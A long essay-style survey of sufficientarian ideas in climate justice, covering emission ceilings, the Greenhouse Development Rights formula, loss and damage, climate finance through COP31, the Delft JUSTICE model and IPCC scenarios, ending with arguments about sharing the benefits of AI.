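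*Sufficiency as a value standard* (Gough, 2023) defines sufficiency as the space between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is based on universal human needs, and the ceiling on planetary boundaries, the limits within which human activity leaves the climate and other natural systems reasonably stable. Consumption above the ceiling is "ungeneralisable" excess, meaning that not everyone could have it without breaking those limits.

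Suppose ten people can safely emit 30 tonnes a year between them and a decent life takes 2 tonnes each. The most that all ten could emit is 3 tonnes each, an equal share of the budget, so living at that level is generalisable but living at 5 tonnes is not. Yet if nine people emit 2 tonnes and the tenth emits 12, the total is still 30 and everyone has enough. A ceiling like the one Hickey derives from the floor would permit this, because it lets a person emit whatever remains once everyone else has enough. Gough's test rules it out, because not everyone could emit 12 tonnes. Both ceilings meet the nine people's needs and keep emissions within the safe limit, so the stricter one seems to rest on a further idea of fairness, probably an egalitarian one.

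A ceiling on emissions also differs from a ceiling on comfort, because if cleaner technology halves the emissions from every activity, people can do twice as much for the same 3 tonnes. Gough nevertheless concludes that cleaner supply can't secure a safe climate by itself, and that cutting demand fairly requires a line between necessities and luxuries. He would have citizens draw that line through public deliberation, but notes that no institution exists for doing so globally. How much demand has to fall depends on how fast countries can build clean energy.

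Meeting everyone's needs may require more emissions than the safe budget allows. If a decent life took 4 tonnes with present technology, ten people would need 40 tonnes, but the safe budget is 30. Schramme (2024), in *Sustainable Sufficientarianism*, takes this conflict seriously, because needs are urgent claims and a theory based on them can seem to permit whatever emissions meet them. Schramme responds by examining the "satisfiers", the means by which people meet a need. Commuters need to get to work, but a bus may serve as well as a car. In his theory, the urgency of someone's claim also depends partly on comparison with other people and other times. For example, a driver with a good bus service has a weaker claim to petrol than a driver with none.

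Questioning satisfiers, the means by which people meet their needs, can considerably reduce the conflict between securing enough for everyone and limiting emissions, since estimates of the energy needed for a decent life assume efficient satisfiers throughout. But officials can also use efficiency as an excuse to lower the minimum, for example by replacing a nurse's car with a bus that stops running before her night shift ends.

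### Paying only out of income above the threshold

Shue argues in *Global environment and international inequality* that three ordinary principles of fairness all assign the costs of protecting the environment to rich countries. The first is that those who gained an unfair advantage by imposing costs on others should bear extra burdens. The second is that those with the most resources should contribute most to a common task. The third, which is sufficientarian, is that it is unfair not to guarantee everyone an adequate minimum when some people have too little for a decent life, others have far more than enough, and there is plenty for everyone.

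Paul Baer, Tom Athanasiou, Sivan Kartha and Eric Kemp-Benedict developed the Greenhouse Development Rights framework from 2007. It turns similar ideas into a four-step formula for sharing the global cost of climate policy.

1. Set a development threshold. They used an income of $7,500 per person a year, adjusted for differences in prices between countries. This was about 25 per cent above a global poverty line of some $16 a day.
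2. Measure capacity to pay by counting only income above the threshold. Someone earning $5,000 has a capacity of zero, and someone earning $30,000 has a capacity of $22,500.
3. Measure responsibility by adding up emissions since 1990, leaving out those from consumption below the threshold. If emissions rise in step with income, a person with an income of $30,000 who emits 12 tonnes gets a quarter of them free, and 9 tonnes count.
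4. Work out each country's share of the world's total capacity and of its total responsibility. The average of the two is its share of the bill.

For 2010 this gave the United States about 33 per cent of the bill, the European Union 26 per cent, China 5.5 per cent and India 0.5 per cent.

Because the calculation uses incomes within each country, two countries with the same average income can owe very different amounts. Suppose two countries have equal populations and an average income of $10,000. In the first, everyone earns exactly that, so capacity is $2,500 per person. In the second, half the people earn $2,500 and half earn $17,500. The richer half have a capacity of $10,000 each, so the average is $5,000, and the second country must pay twice as much towards the capacity half of the bill. It pays more because more of its income is above the line, not because the formula gives any weight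 to equality.

The exemption would protect poor people only if governments passed it on. A country could pay its share with a flat tax on fuel, which would take money from the people whose income the formula left out. The $7,500 threshold also needs updating, since that amount buys less now than it did when the framework appeared. No climate treaty has adopted the method, although campaigners and researchers have used it to judge whether countries are doing their part.

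### What polluters owe to people below the line

In UN climate talks, "loss and damage" means the harm that remains after countries have cut emissions and adapted as far as they will. Treaties don't define it precisely, and the definition affects who gets paid. García-Portela (2024), in *A Minimal Capabilities-Based Account of Loss and Damage*, proposes that loss and damage occur at least when climate change pushes someone below, or further below, a sufficient level of any central capability on Nussbaum's list.

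García-Portela uses a threshold for two reasons. The first is the non-identity problem. Her threshold definition of harm, like Meyer and Roser's, can cover people who would not exist without past emissions. The second is that it gives priority to the losses of people below the threshold. A multimillionaire who loses his twentieth house to a coastal flood is worse off, but compensating him would cost a great deal and hardly affect his life. García-Portela claims only that the losses of people below the threshold should come first, not that losses like his never count.

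García-Portela's *Rectifying Climate Injustice* uses the threshold to identify the victims of emissions and the polluter pays principle to identify who owes them. On her Continuity Account, everyone has a duty not to emit in ways that infringe human rights by pushing people below the threshold. When emissions do that anyway, the duty continues as a duty to repair the harm, whether or not the polluter knew about it at the time. *Continuity, attribution and loss and damage* (2025) argues that this account of historical responsibility is indeterminate.

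Mintz-Woo (2025), in *Sufficientarianism, Thresholds, and Climate Loss and Damage*, makes three criticisms. The first concerns the payers. García-Portela also uses the threshold to stop polluters from paying so much that they fall below it themselves. Mintz-Woo thinks this protection is redundant, because the payers are countries and most of the large historical emitters are rich. In Britain, the top tenth of earners receive 36 per cent of national income. Taking 5 percentage points from them would leave them with 31 per cent and raise about £135 billion a year from an income of £2.7 trillion. (Mintz-Woo's own figure, £1.3 billion, is an arithmetical slip that understates the case a hundredfold.)

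That shows Britain could pay without pushing anyone into poverty. It is weak evidence that Britain would pay, since 5 per cent of national income is about seven times what the UN asks rich countries to give in aid. Mintz-Woo replies that any country willing to pay such sums to foreigners would also be willing to look after its own poor, because voters generally prefer domestic spending. That may be right, but the threshold is the reason for such a country to tax its top earners rather than everyone's heating. Mintz-Woo's list of large historical emitters also includes China and India, and many people in India live close to any plausible threshold.

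The second criticism is about risk. García-Portela defines loss and damage by what has actually happened, but governments have to set up insurance and relief funds beforehand, when nobody knows who will fall below the line. They must decide whether a fund should cover a household with a 1 per cent chance of ruin, or only one with a 25 per cent chance. The answer also depends on how households are grouped, because if ten households each face an independent risk of 10 per cent, the chance that at least one is ruined is 65 per cent. The same flood may also ruin a family in a single-storey house but only inconvenience neighbours who live on an upper floor.

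Expected shortfall, the measure that Adler and colleagues' approach supports, addresses part of this, because a fund can spend the most where the expected shortfall is greatest, without setting a cut-off. But the fund needs information about each household, which is expensive to collect. It could instead use a rough rule, such as a fixed payment to every home in a village where the water rises above one metre, and accept that some of the money will go to people who would have stayed above the line anyway.

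The third criticism concerns people who are harmed but still have enough. If their losses also count as loss and damage, the threshold no longer defines loss and damage, and García-Portela has to say which of these losses count and why. If they don't count, losses that polluters demonstrably caused fall outside the policies designed for such losses.

### Harm that leaves people with enough

Mintz-Woo's alternative starts from externalities, which are effects on bystanders who had no say in the activity that caused them. If a factory sells its goods abroad and poisons the water of a community downstream, it seems to owe that community something. The community's claim would be much weaker if it had bought all the goods itself, because it could then have reduced the pollution by buying fewer. Most victims of climate change are like the community in the first case, so emitters owe them for the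 whole loss, however well off the victims are.

By the same reasoning, Mintz-Woo thinks that if a warmer climate brings more tourists to Sweden, Swedish hotels owe emitters something in return, because they gain from emissions they didn't pay for. This is why the principle is called "Polluter Pays, Then Receives". Emitters would have to pay before receiving anything, or at least at the same time, and they would still pay far more than they received because the harms of emissions greatly exceed the benefits.

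Suppose the minimum is 10 units and warming affects three people.

| | Before | After | Owed on the threshold account, at least | Owed on Mintz-Woo's principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 12 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Shopkeeper | 30 | 22 | 0 | 8 |
| Hotel owner | 40 | 43 | 0 | −3 |

On Mintz-Woo's principle, the polluter owes 14 units and can later collect 3. But suppose it hands over only 7, which would still be generous by the standards of climate finance. If a fund divides the 7 units in proportion to losses, the shopkeeper gets 4 and the farmer gets 3, which brings the farmer to 9, still below the minimum. If the fund secures the minimum first, the farmer gets 4 and reaches the minimum of 10, and 3 are left for the pair's remaining losses.

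This suggests using the threshold to decide who is paid first, and the size of the loss to decide how much the polluter owes. Sufficientarians can accept this, because even the negative thesis doesn't imply that a thief may keep what he stole from a rich man, and the polluter's debt to the shopkeeper is more like a thief's debt than a duty to share. So the answer to the third criticism may be that polluters also owe a debt for harm above the line, but should pay more urgent debts first.

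Without a threshold, however, the non-identity problem returns. If the shopkeeper would never have been born without our emissions, it is hard to say what her 8 units are a loss from. Mintz-Woo mentions changing populations as one complication the principle still has to address. For people already alive, the principle works well without a threshold.

Both accounts also work poorly for people who were poor before the storm. If a family falls from 7 units to 5, full compensation would only return it to 7, still below the minimum of 10. *Resilience and nonideal justice in climate loss and damage governance* argues that victims are entitled to a threshold of capabilities for resilience, and that responsibility should depend on capacity and solidarity instead of past emissions. That would bring the family up to 10. It would also shift some responsibility from poor countries that have emitted a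 lot to rich countries that have emitted little.

### What governments are paying

Actual payments are far below what any of these principles would require. The UN Environment Programme estimates that developing countries will need about $305 billion a year by 2035 to adapt to climate change. According to allAfrica (2026), they received between $28.2 billion and $31.7 billion from developed countries in 2024, only $1 billion more than the year before. If this funding kept growing by $1 billion a year, it would meet less than 14 per cent of the need in 2035. Xinhua's *UNEP urges increase in adaptation financing as climate risks intensify* (2026) reports that support from one developing country to another grew from $3.8 billion in 2019 to $9.6 billion in 2024.

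In 2025 the UN climate conference in Brazil, COP30, called for adaptation finance to triple by 2035. IISD's *COP 30 Outcome* reports that negotiators had weakened an earlier proposal to triple it by 2030, and that they gave no baseline for measuring the increase. Global Issues' *'The world is not ready'* (2026) reports that tripling would provide at most about $88 billion, or 29 per cent of the need. At COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, countries considered a target of $120 billion, which would cover 39 per cent, but Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that they didn't agree on it.

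COP31 also ended without an overall political agreement. The EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the final draft, which had no clear reference to phasing down fossil fuels or increasing finance. Writing for Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*. They argue that it insisted on the fossil fuel wording when many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weakness on finance. Negotiators settled 36 narrower items, including new arrangements for the UN's Adaptation Fund, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*.

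Total climate finance looks better. Thwaites (2026), in *Five Things to Watch on Climate Finance at COP31*, notes that developed countries mobilised a record $136.7 billion in 2024, against a goal of $300 billion a year by 2035. But this includes private investment, which tends to go to projects that can repay investors, such as solar farms, rather than those that can't, such as cyclone shelters.

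Direct public spending, which the shelter depends on, is in more danger. Gabbatiss (2026), in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*, calculates that developed countries have pledged $11.7 billion a year for the next few years, down from around $40 billion. Most of the old pledges ran out in 2025, the United States has withdrawn, and Britain is the only major donor with a new pledge. Germany, France and Japan had not yet announced plans, so spending may not fall as far as pledges have.

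Funding for loss and damage is tiny compared with the need, which Mintz-Woo cites estimates as putting at hundreds of billions of dollars in 2025. After floods in Nepal and China in August 2026, the UN's loss and damage fund provisionally set aside an extra $21.6 million so that countries could apply outside the normal period. Carbon Brief puts Nepal's claim of $20 million at 0.7 per cent of what the floods cost. Hong (2026) reports in *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* that developing countries at COP31 asked for a way to release money quickly after a disaster and for language calling on developed countries to contribute more. The final text included neither.

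### Should climate money go where it helps people most?

Bill Gates, a major funder of global health and clean energy, argued in his October 2025 essay "Three Tough Truths About Climate" that climate change is serious, and worst for the poor, but won't end civilisation. He also argued that temperature isn't the best measure of progress, and that health and prosperity are the best protection against a warmer climate. He wanted governments to judge climate spending by how much it improves people's lives, especially in the poorest countries. He cited the Climate Impact Lab, a research group, which found that projected deaths from climate change fall by more than half when the projections account for expected economic growth in low-income countries. He still wanted the world to reach zero emissions, mainly by making clean technology as cheap as the alternatives.

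For a small aid budget, the estimates support Gates. Charity evaluators estimate that malaria prevention saves a child's life for roughly $5,000, so $10 million would save about 2,000 lives. At $100 a tonne, the same money would prevent 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. The researcher Daniel Bressler estimated in 2021 that every 4,434 tonnes emitted in 2020 would cause one extra death from heat by the end of the century, so those cuts would save about 23 people. Bressler left out deaths from floods, storms and hunger, but even if the cuts saved ten times as many people, malaria prevention would save far more.

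Several climate scientists objected, including Michael Mann of the University of Pennsylvania, who replied that Gates had things backwards because nothing threatens developing countries more than the climate crisis. Katharine Hayhoe of Texas Tech University argued that climate change makes disease and hunger worse, so it isn't a separate problem competing with them for money. These replies count against assuming that warming won't affect poor countries' growth. If droughts keep the poorest farmers poor, the growth that is supposed to protect them may not reach them. The replies don't refute the calculation about $10 million, because a small contribution to solving an enormous problem can still achieve little.

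The comparison also applies only to money that could have gone to either purpose. When Germany replaces a coal plant with wind farms, it spends its own electricity customers' money, and closing the wind farms would not free that money for mosquito nets in Malawi. Adaptation money, however, comes largely from aid, and there Gates's test seems right. A sufficientarian would change the test to ask how many people the money brings closer to having enough, instead of how much welfare it adds in total. But governments have not made the trade that Gates proposed. Gabbatiss reports that many European countries have cut their overall aid budgets, so the money missing from climate pledges has not obviously gone to vaccines.

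## What do climate models recommend when they are told to protect a minimum?

Gates's comparison concerned a single aid budget. Economists make similar comparisons for the whole world over centuries, using integrated assessment models, which combine a model of the economy with a model of the climate. The results depend on the goal the modellers set, and a few teams have now set the goal of protecting a minimum for everyone.

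### How a model picks a policy

In a typical model, each region's economy produces goods and emissions. The emissions warm the climate, and the warming damages later production. A region can pay to cut its emissions. Consumption is the output left after damages, emission cuts and investment, and it stands in for well-being. A policy specifies what share of its emissions each region cuts each year.

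The computer calculates what everyone would consume under one policy, uses a social welfare function to turn those amounts into a score, and repeats this for thousands of other policies. The function affects which policy scores highest, but not how much warming or growth a given policy causes.

Many models don't use such a function and instead calculate the cheapest way to reach a chosen temperature. *Utilitarian benchmarks for emissions and pledges* (2021) reports that two leading models produced a lower peak temperature, and better results for human development and equity, when they used a utilitarian score than when they minimised costs. A dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so a utilitarian has reason to make rich countries cut emissions more, and deep cuts then do less harm to people's lives.

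### The Delft model and its four versions

*Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Biswas, Osika and colleagues, 2025) criticises traditional models for pursuing a single objective. Its own model, JUSTICE, was developed at Delft University of Technology and divides the world into 57 regions over 286 years. Because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate responds to emissions, JUSTICE runs each policy through 1,001 versions of the climate, all consistent with the warming observed so far. A single policy therefore produces about 16 million figures for consumption per person. The model averages these figures across the climate versions, then combines the averages across regions, and then across years.

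The Delft team ran the model with four social welfare functions. For each function, a search program made five runs of 150,000 trials. It tracked four measures: welfare, the number of years above a temperature limit, the welfare lost to climate damage and the welfare lost to the cost of cutting emissions. No policy was best on all four measures, so the team took the policies in the top tenth for welfare and picked the one with the best climate result.

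| Version | What the score measures | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Consumption, with each extra dollar worth less | Rich and poor regions cut at similar rates |
| Sufficientarian | The same, after subtracting a minimum from every region's consumption | Slow cuts at first, faster ones around 2050, and the most warming by 2100 |
| Prioritarian | Consumption, with extra weight for poorer regions | Fast early cuts, mostly in rich regions, and less than 2°C of warming |
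| Egalitarian | The prioritarian score, reduced by inequality between regions | Fast early cuts, spread more evenly, and less than 2°C of warming |

The sufficientarian policy had the worst temperature result, even though the team had picked the coolest of its high-scoring policies. It also divided the cuts among regions much as the utilitarian policy did. When the team selected for the best temperature result, the utilitarian policy put most of the burden on the poorest countries of sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia and little or none on Russia. Shue's objection to making poor people give up necessities would apply fully to that policy.

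No journal seems to have published the four-way comparison. Biswas, Zatarain Salazar and Kwakkel's conference slides, *Normatively Robust Mitigation Policy to Equitably Distribute the Remaining Carbon Budget* (2025), list the team's main paper on the model as "In Review". In June 2026, the record for the model's code, HIPPO Lab's *JUSTICE* (2023), still listed the 2025 paper by Biswas, Osika and colleagues as the only paper to cite.

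### The sufficientarian formula

The team set the minimum at $1.25 a day in 2005 prices, which was then the World Bank's international poverty line and comes to about $456 a year. If c is a region's average yearly consumption per person, the region's score is

u(c − 456), where u(x) = x^(1 − λ)/(1 − λ), or ln x if λ = 1.

λ sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value. When λ is 1 or more, the score falls towards minus infinity as c falls towards $456. A policy that takes even one region down to $456 would therefore score so badly that the search avoids it.

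This rule differs from both the headcount rule and the shortfall rule. It rejects any policy that leaves a region below the line, whether it leaves one there or ten, so it doesn't rank those policies against each other. Above the line, it adds up welfare as a utilitarian would. Kwakkel, in *Climate justice and equity in integrated assessment models*, describes it as maximising the sum of utility above a threshold. Nearly everything in this version of the model is therefore decided by what happens above the threshold, which Frankfurt thought morally unimportant.

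The team considered a rule that was prioritarian below the line and utilitarian above it, which would have been closer to Crisp's and Benbaji's views. It rejected this rule partly on the grounds that switching rules at a threshold violates continuity. But a rule can change at the threshold without a jump, as the formula for Benbaji's weak sufficientarianism does, so the team could have kept continuity without treating the minimum as an absolute barrier.

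It is also unclear what the computer calculated, because the team's printed formula doesn't match its description. The formula averages c − 456 over all the regions and then applies u to the result, so the barrier protects only the world average. If two regions of equal population are at $500 and $40,000, and the poorer one drops to $400, below the minimum, the average of c − 456 falls only from $19,794 to $19,744 and the score hardly changes. The team says that any region below the line sends welfare to minus infinity, which is true only if u is applied to each region separately, as the team presumably intended.

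### Can a line of $456 make any difference?

JUSTICE uses a single average for consumption in all of sub-Saharan Africa except South Africa. The World Bank estimated that nearly half the people in sub-Saharan Africa lived on less than $1.25 a day in 2010, but average consumption was well above that. If two-fifths of a region's people live on $300 a year and the rest on $2,000, the average is $1,320. The formula would count everyone in that region as having enough until the average fell by about 65 per cent, to $1.25 a day. The model's scenarios also assume economic growth, which makes such a fall even less likely.

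The model also averages consumption over the 1,001 climates before it applies the minimum, which can hide shortfalls in some of them. If a region would have $300 per person in 100 of those climates and $1,200 in the other 901, its average is $1,110 and it meets the minimum. The town made the same mistake when it looked only at the expected well-being of the woman by the river. A rule based on expected shortfall would count the shortfalls in the 100 bad climates.

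So the minimum probably never ruled out a policy that the search would otherwise have chosen. The subtraction may explain why the sufficientarian version still differed from the utilitarian one. Suppose average consumption in a poor region grows from $1,320 today to $8,000 in 75 years, and λ is 1. Under the utilitarian formula, an extra dollar today is worth 8,000/1,320, or 6.1 times as much as an extra dollar then. Subtracting $456 from both levels makes it worth 7,544/864, or 8.7 times as much. For a rich region growing from $30,000 to $80,000, the subtraction raises the ratio by only 1 per cent.

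Cutting emissions costs money now and brings benefits later, so the subtraction makes early cuts in poor regions look worse. In this example, it has the same effect as raising the yearly discount rate by about half a percentage point. This fits the team's remark that the sufficientarian version leaves room for developing countries to grow. But the subtraction also means that the model delays cuts because poor regions are poor today, without testing whether warming will push anyone below the minimum in the future.

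(If the computer used the formula as printed, the subtraction would hardly matter. With world average consumption growing from $10,000 to $40,000, it would be like adding 0.05 points to the discount rate. The gap between the two versions would then need some other explanation, such as the way the team picked one policy from each set.)

### Discounting in two versions but not the others

The function u already gives less weight to gains for future people who are richer than we are. JUSTICE can also apply a pure rate of time preference, ρ, which gives welfare less weight simply because it is in the future, multiplying welfare t years from now by (1 + ρ)^(−t). At 1.5 per cent a year, a rate the economist William Nordhaus used, a unit of welfare in 75 years counts for about a third as much as one today. At the 0.1 per cent that Nicholas Stern used in his 2006 review of climate economics for the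 British government, it counts for 93 per cent as much.

The Delft team acknowledged that any discount on future welfare violates the principle of treating people equally regardless of when they live. It kept the discount in the utilitarian and sufficientarian versions because modellers usually use one with utilitarian scores. It apparently left the discount out of the prioritarian and egalitarian versions, which were also the only two that kept warming below 2°C.

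Prioritarians may well favour faster cuts than sufficientarians do, but these runs can't show it, because either the ethical view or the discount could have caused the difference. Running all four versions once with the discount and once without would separate the two effects. The comparison between the utilitarian and sufficientarian versions is fairer, because the team discounted both.

Sufficientarians have no obvious reason to accept the discount. A child without safe water in 2100 has the same claim to it as a child today, and Meyer and Roser's case for a minimum across generations depends on taking that claim seriously. The discount has no effect at the line itself, because a third of minus infinity is still minus infinity. It shrinks only the welfare above the line, but if no region ever comes near the line, the model's results depend entirely on that discounted welfare.

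### A higher line, or one that includes safety

The World Bank has since raised its own line several times, most recently in 2025, to $3.00 a day in 2021 prices. Raising the line in this formula could make the delay worse, even though it is the obvious remedy. With a line of $1,200, the poor region in the example is only $120 above it, and an extra dollar today is worth 57 times as much as one in 75 years. That is like adding 3 percentage points to the discount rate, and it would give the region a very strong reason to put off its own cuts.

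The poor region would also have a stronger case for making others cut emissions first. A dollar there is worth 23 times as much as a dollar in the region at $30,000 when there is no line, and 240 times as much with a line of $1,200. Total cuts could therefore rise or fall, depending on how much more the rich regions can cut.

The formula could not rank policies if the line were above $1,320, because the poor region would start below it and every policy would score minus infinity from the first year. It therefore can't use the $7,500 threshold in the Greenhouse Development Rights framework. A shortfall score can start with most of the world below the line and still rank policies by how quickly they bring people up to it.

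The consumption line also leaves out most of the minimum that climate policy is supposed to protect. A family can spend $5 a day and still breathe smoke or live in the path of a flood. A modeller could add a second condition, such as keeping a region's risk of deadly heat below a set level in at least 99 per cent of the 1,001 climates. Like the Dutch flood standard, this would limit risk directly. A policy that let temperatures climb too far would then fail even if average consumption kept growing.

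The Delft team has tried something similar in a version it calls limitarian. As Biswas and colleagues describe it, the model first caps total future emissions at an amount meant to keep warming below 2°C, then divides that amount according to a utilitarian or prioritarian rule. A sufficientarian rule could divide it too. Limited warming would then be an assumption of the model, not a result, so the outcome would not be evidence that sufficientarianism leads to a cooler or hotter world.

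### How much depends on the ethical view?

*Normative Uncertainty Dominates Near-Term Mitigation Policy Decisions in Integrated Assessment Models* (Biswas, Zatarain Salazar and Kwakkel, 2026) measured how much different sources of uncertainty contribute to the variance in recommended emissions cuts for 2050. Normative uncertainty, meaning disagreement about values, explained more than half of the variance. Uncertainty about population and economic growth came second and became more important towards 2100. Uncertainty about how the climate responds to emissions mattered least.

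In these runs, the choice between utilitarian and prioritarian scores mainly determined which regions cut emissions. The total cut depended on which of the best policies within each view was chosen, and so on how much weight temperature got against the other objectives. That weighting is also a question of values, but two utilitarians could disagree about it, so the results don't show that the choice between theories of justice explains half of climate policy. The share explained by disagreement about values also depends on the range of ethical settings the researchers allowed, and a narrower range would have made it smaller.

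An earlier study at Delft, *Climate Justice Behind the Veil of Aggregation* (Reddel, 2022), reached a similar conclusion. It added utilitarian, sufficientarian, egalitarian and prioritarian scores to an older model called RICE. Each score had one version that combined everything into a single measure of welfare and another that counted losses from climate damage separately. Counting the losses separately changed the recommended policies more than switching between ethical views did. When everything is combined, growth in total welfare can hide these losses under any of the four views.

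Zatarain Salazar, Biswas and Kwakkel (2026) conclude from this kind of work, in *Decision-Making under Normative Uncertainty*, that better evidence may help negotiators who disagree because they expect different rates of economic growth. But they argue that more climate research won't settle a disagreement about whose losses matter most, so negotiators need to argue about ethics.

### Looking for a minimum in the IPCC's scenarios

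JUSTICE is a small model built to explore ethical questions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, collects scenarios from large models for its reports, and governments are more likely to see those results. Hardly any of the large models' builders set out to protect a minimum, but researchers can check afterwards whether their scenarios do.

*Exploring patterns of distributional justice in global climate change mitigation scenarios* (Scheifinger, Brutschin and colleagues, 2026) examines 574 scenarios from the IPCC's latest full assessment, all with a better than even chance of keeping warming below 2.5°C. It covers energy for buildings, energy for transport and meat consumption in ten world regions between 2020 and 2050. A scenario counts as sufficientarian for one of these goods if every region reaches a minimum threshold, limitarian if every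 region stays below an upper limit, and prioritarian if a sum that gives extra weight to poorer regions goes up.

The energy thresholds differ by region and are based on estimates of the energy needed to end energy deprivation. Scheifinger and colleagues used a demanding set, from a future of rapid innovation and high energy use, and an easier set, from a future of low demand. For meat, they used a minimum of 90 kilocalories per person a day and a limit of 210. They set the minimum above zero to avoid prescribing a meatless diet. But this means that a region of contented vegetarians counts as having too little. Nussbaum's capabilities are meant to avoid this kind of error, which confuses fasting with starving.

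Prioritarian patterns were the most common. Sufficientarian ones were more common than scenarios in which total consumption per person rose, though how often they appeared depended on the set of thresholds. A scenario that passed the sufficientarian test for some good also passed another test more than 90 per cent of the time. The tests aren't equally hard, so the prevalence of prioritarian patterns doesn't show that modellers lean towards prioritarianism. A scenario fails the sufficientarian test if a single region is below its threshold, whereas a prioritarian sum can rise while one region falls behind.

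Scheifinger and colleagues found every pattern even among the scenarios with the least warming, and they found no sign that fairness between regions conflicted with cutting emissions. This is some evidence that the JUSTICE result does not reflect a general conflict between a minimum and a safe climate, though it shows only that modellers can construct a scenario that has both. Most of the scenarios share one storyline about population and growth, in which development continues at a moderate pace and income gaps narrow somewhat. The researchers think this storyline largely explains the patterns.

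### Why carbon removal seems to help

Sufficientarian patterns appeared most consistently in scenarios that rely on removing carbon dioxide from the air. According to Scheifinger and colleagues, this is because large-scale removal permits more energy use overall, which makes it easier for every region to reach its threshold.

They put a scenario in the removal group if the world's energy demand rises between 2020 and 2050 and fossil fuels still supply more of it than renewables do in 2050. They did not measure how much carbon each scenario removes to sort them, but inferred that a scenario like this must depend heavily on removal to meet its climate goal. The second group contains scenarios with falling demand, and the third contains those with rising demand and mostly renewable energy.

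The removal scenarios are defined partly by rising energy use, so it's not surprising that they do better on an energy threshold than scenarios defined by falling use. The comparison with the renewable scenarios is more informative, since demand rises in both groups. But the removal scenarios mostly allow more warming than the renewable ones, so some of their advantage may come from weaker climate goals rather than from removal. If removal technology is never deployed at the assumed scale, people will have had the energy but not the protection from extreme weather.

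The thresholds also measure energy use, although people need warmth, light and transport. If a draughty flat takes 10 gigajoules a year to heat and an equally warm insulated one takes 5, only the draughty flat meets a threshold of 8. None of the scenarios based on the IPCC community's most sustainable storyline met the demanding threshold for energy in buildings. Scheifinger and colleagues suggest that this may be because efficiency had reduced the energy people needed to below the threshold.

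Scheifinger and colleagues suggest showing people simple graphs of possible futures and asking which is fairest. In a pilot with 24 people, the most popular graph showed regions becoming equal. But when participants explained their choices, more of them said that everyone should be above some level, or that consumption should have a limit, than said that everyone should consume the same. The group was tiny, but the result gives modellers reason to consider that people may prefer an equal outcome because they want everyone to have enough.

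### Poor countries at the floor, rich countries far above it

A scenario can pass the regional test and still leave many people without enough. *Large inequalities in climate mitigation scenarios are not supported by theories of distributive justice* (Millward-Hopkins, Saheb and Hickel, 2024) gives two reasons. Inequality within a country puts many people below its average, and poor countries use some of their energy to make goods for export to richer ones.

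Millward-Hopkins and colleagues worry mainly that modellers will put poor countries exactly at the floor and let rich ones consume as much as the carbon budget allows, perhaps ten times more. They argue that the usual defences of inequality fail between countries. A worker may train for a better job after seeing what a colleague earns, but seeing Swiss incomes gives people in Rwanda no such incentive. People in a poor country also cannot vote on a rich country's taxes or freely move there. The researchers therefore want average living standards in all countries to converge. Within each country, they would guarantee a floor and let democratic debate settle how much inequality to allow above it.

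To see how much of this a sufficientarian needs to accept, suppose two regions have equal populations and enough clean energy for an average of 40 gigajoules per person. A decent life takes 15 gigajoules, and in both regions the richer half uses twice as much energy as the poorer half.

| Average in the poor region | Average in the rich region | Poorer half of the poor region | Poorer half of the rich region |
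|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 65 | 10 | 43.3 |
| 22.5 | 57.5 | 15 | 38.3 |
| 40 | 40 | 26.7 | 26.7 |

The first row passes a test based on regional averages, but a quarter of all the people in the two regions fall short. A sufficientarian who looks at individuals has to reject it, so sufficientarians share part of Millward-Hopkins and colleagues' complaint. In the second row, everyone has enough, although the rich region still uses more than twice as much energy. Moving to the third row requires a reason other than securing the minimum.

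One possible reason is a safety margin, since a drought or a recession would push the poorer half of the poor region below 15 in the second row but probably not in the third. Another is the history of colonialism and unequal trade, which Millward-Hopkins and colleagues cite. A debt for past wrongs, like a polluter's debt, doesn't disappear when the victim has enough, but paying it would bring every country to exactly the same average only by coincidence. To justify full convergence, Millward-Hopkins and colleagues rely on the egalitarian claim that all people are entitled to the same quality of life, which defenders of the negative thesis reject.

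## Is a guaranteed minimum the right way to share the benefits of AI?

Whether people who have enough are owed anything more is also the main question about sharing the benefits of AI. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) introduces this question with two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, began using forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births, and they kept them secret for more than three generations. In 1959 an engineer at Volvo invented the three-point seat belt, and the company let its competitors use it free of charge. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone in the world has a claim to benefit from advanced technologies such as AI by receiving actual goods, services or money, not just an opportunity. They think a guaranteed minimum would satisfy only part of that claim.

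### Claims that stop at the minimum

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument from human rights uses a modest account of those rights, based on basic needs and capabilities. If a technology is the only way, or the best feasible way, to give people adequate food, health care or schooling, people who lack those things have a claim to it. When a state fails to provide these things, the duty can pass to whoever is able to help, including the companies that control the technology. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call this argument "capped" because human rights give people no further claim once their basic needs are met.

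Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give four other arguments, which they think reach further. The argument from beneficence is that people who can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice ought to do it. AI is very expensive to build, but they reply that the cost is small compared with the possible benefit to the world. A defender of the negative thesis can accept this argument as a point about kindness, since the thesis concerns only justice.

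The argument from birth conflicts with the negative thesis. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before the age of five as one born in a high-income country. Many people think it is unfair for one person to be worse off than another through no fault of their own, and that unfairness remains even when both have enough. Critics can accept that such luck is unfair and still deny that anyone has a duty to correct it.

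On the argument from shared knowledge, AI developers owe a debt because they rely on centuries of science, on public data and on publicly funded schools and power grids. The philosopher Robert Nozick held that people don't have to pay for benefits that simply come their way. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that AI companies actively collect this knowledge on an industrial scale and make money from it. Like a polluter's debt, this one could be owed even to people who are comfortably off. Whether it is owed to everyone is less clear, because a young child or a fisherman on a remote island has contributed very little. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that nobody could trace each person's contribution, so the best practical way to pay the debt is to spread the benefits widely. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how large each payment should be.

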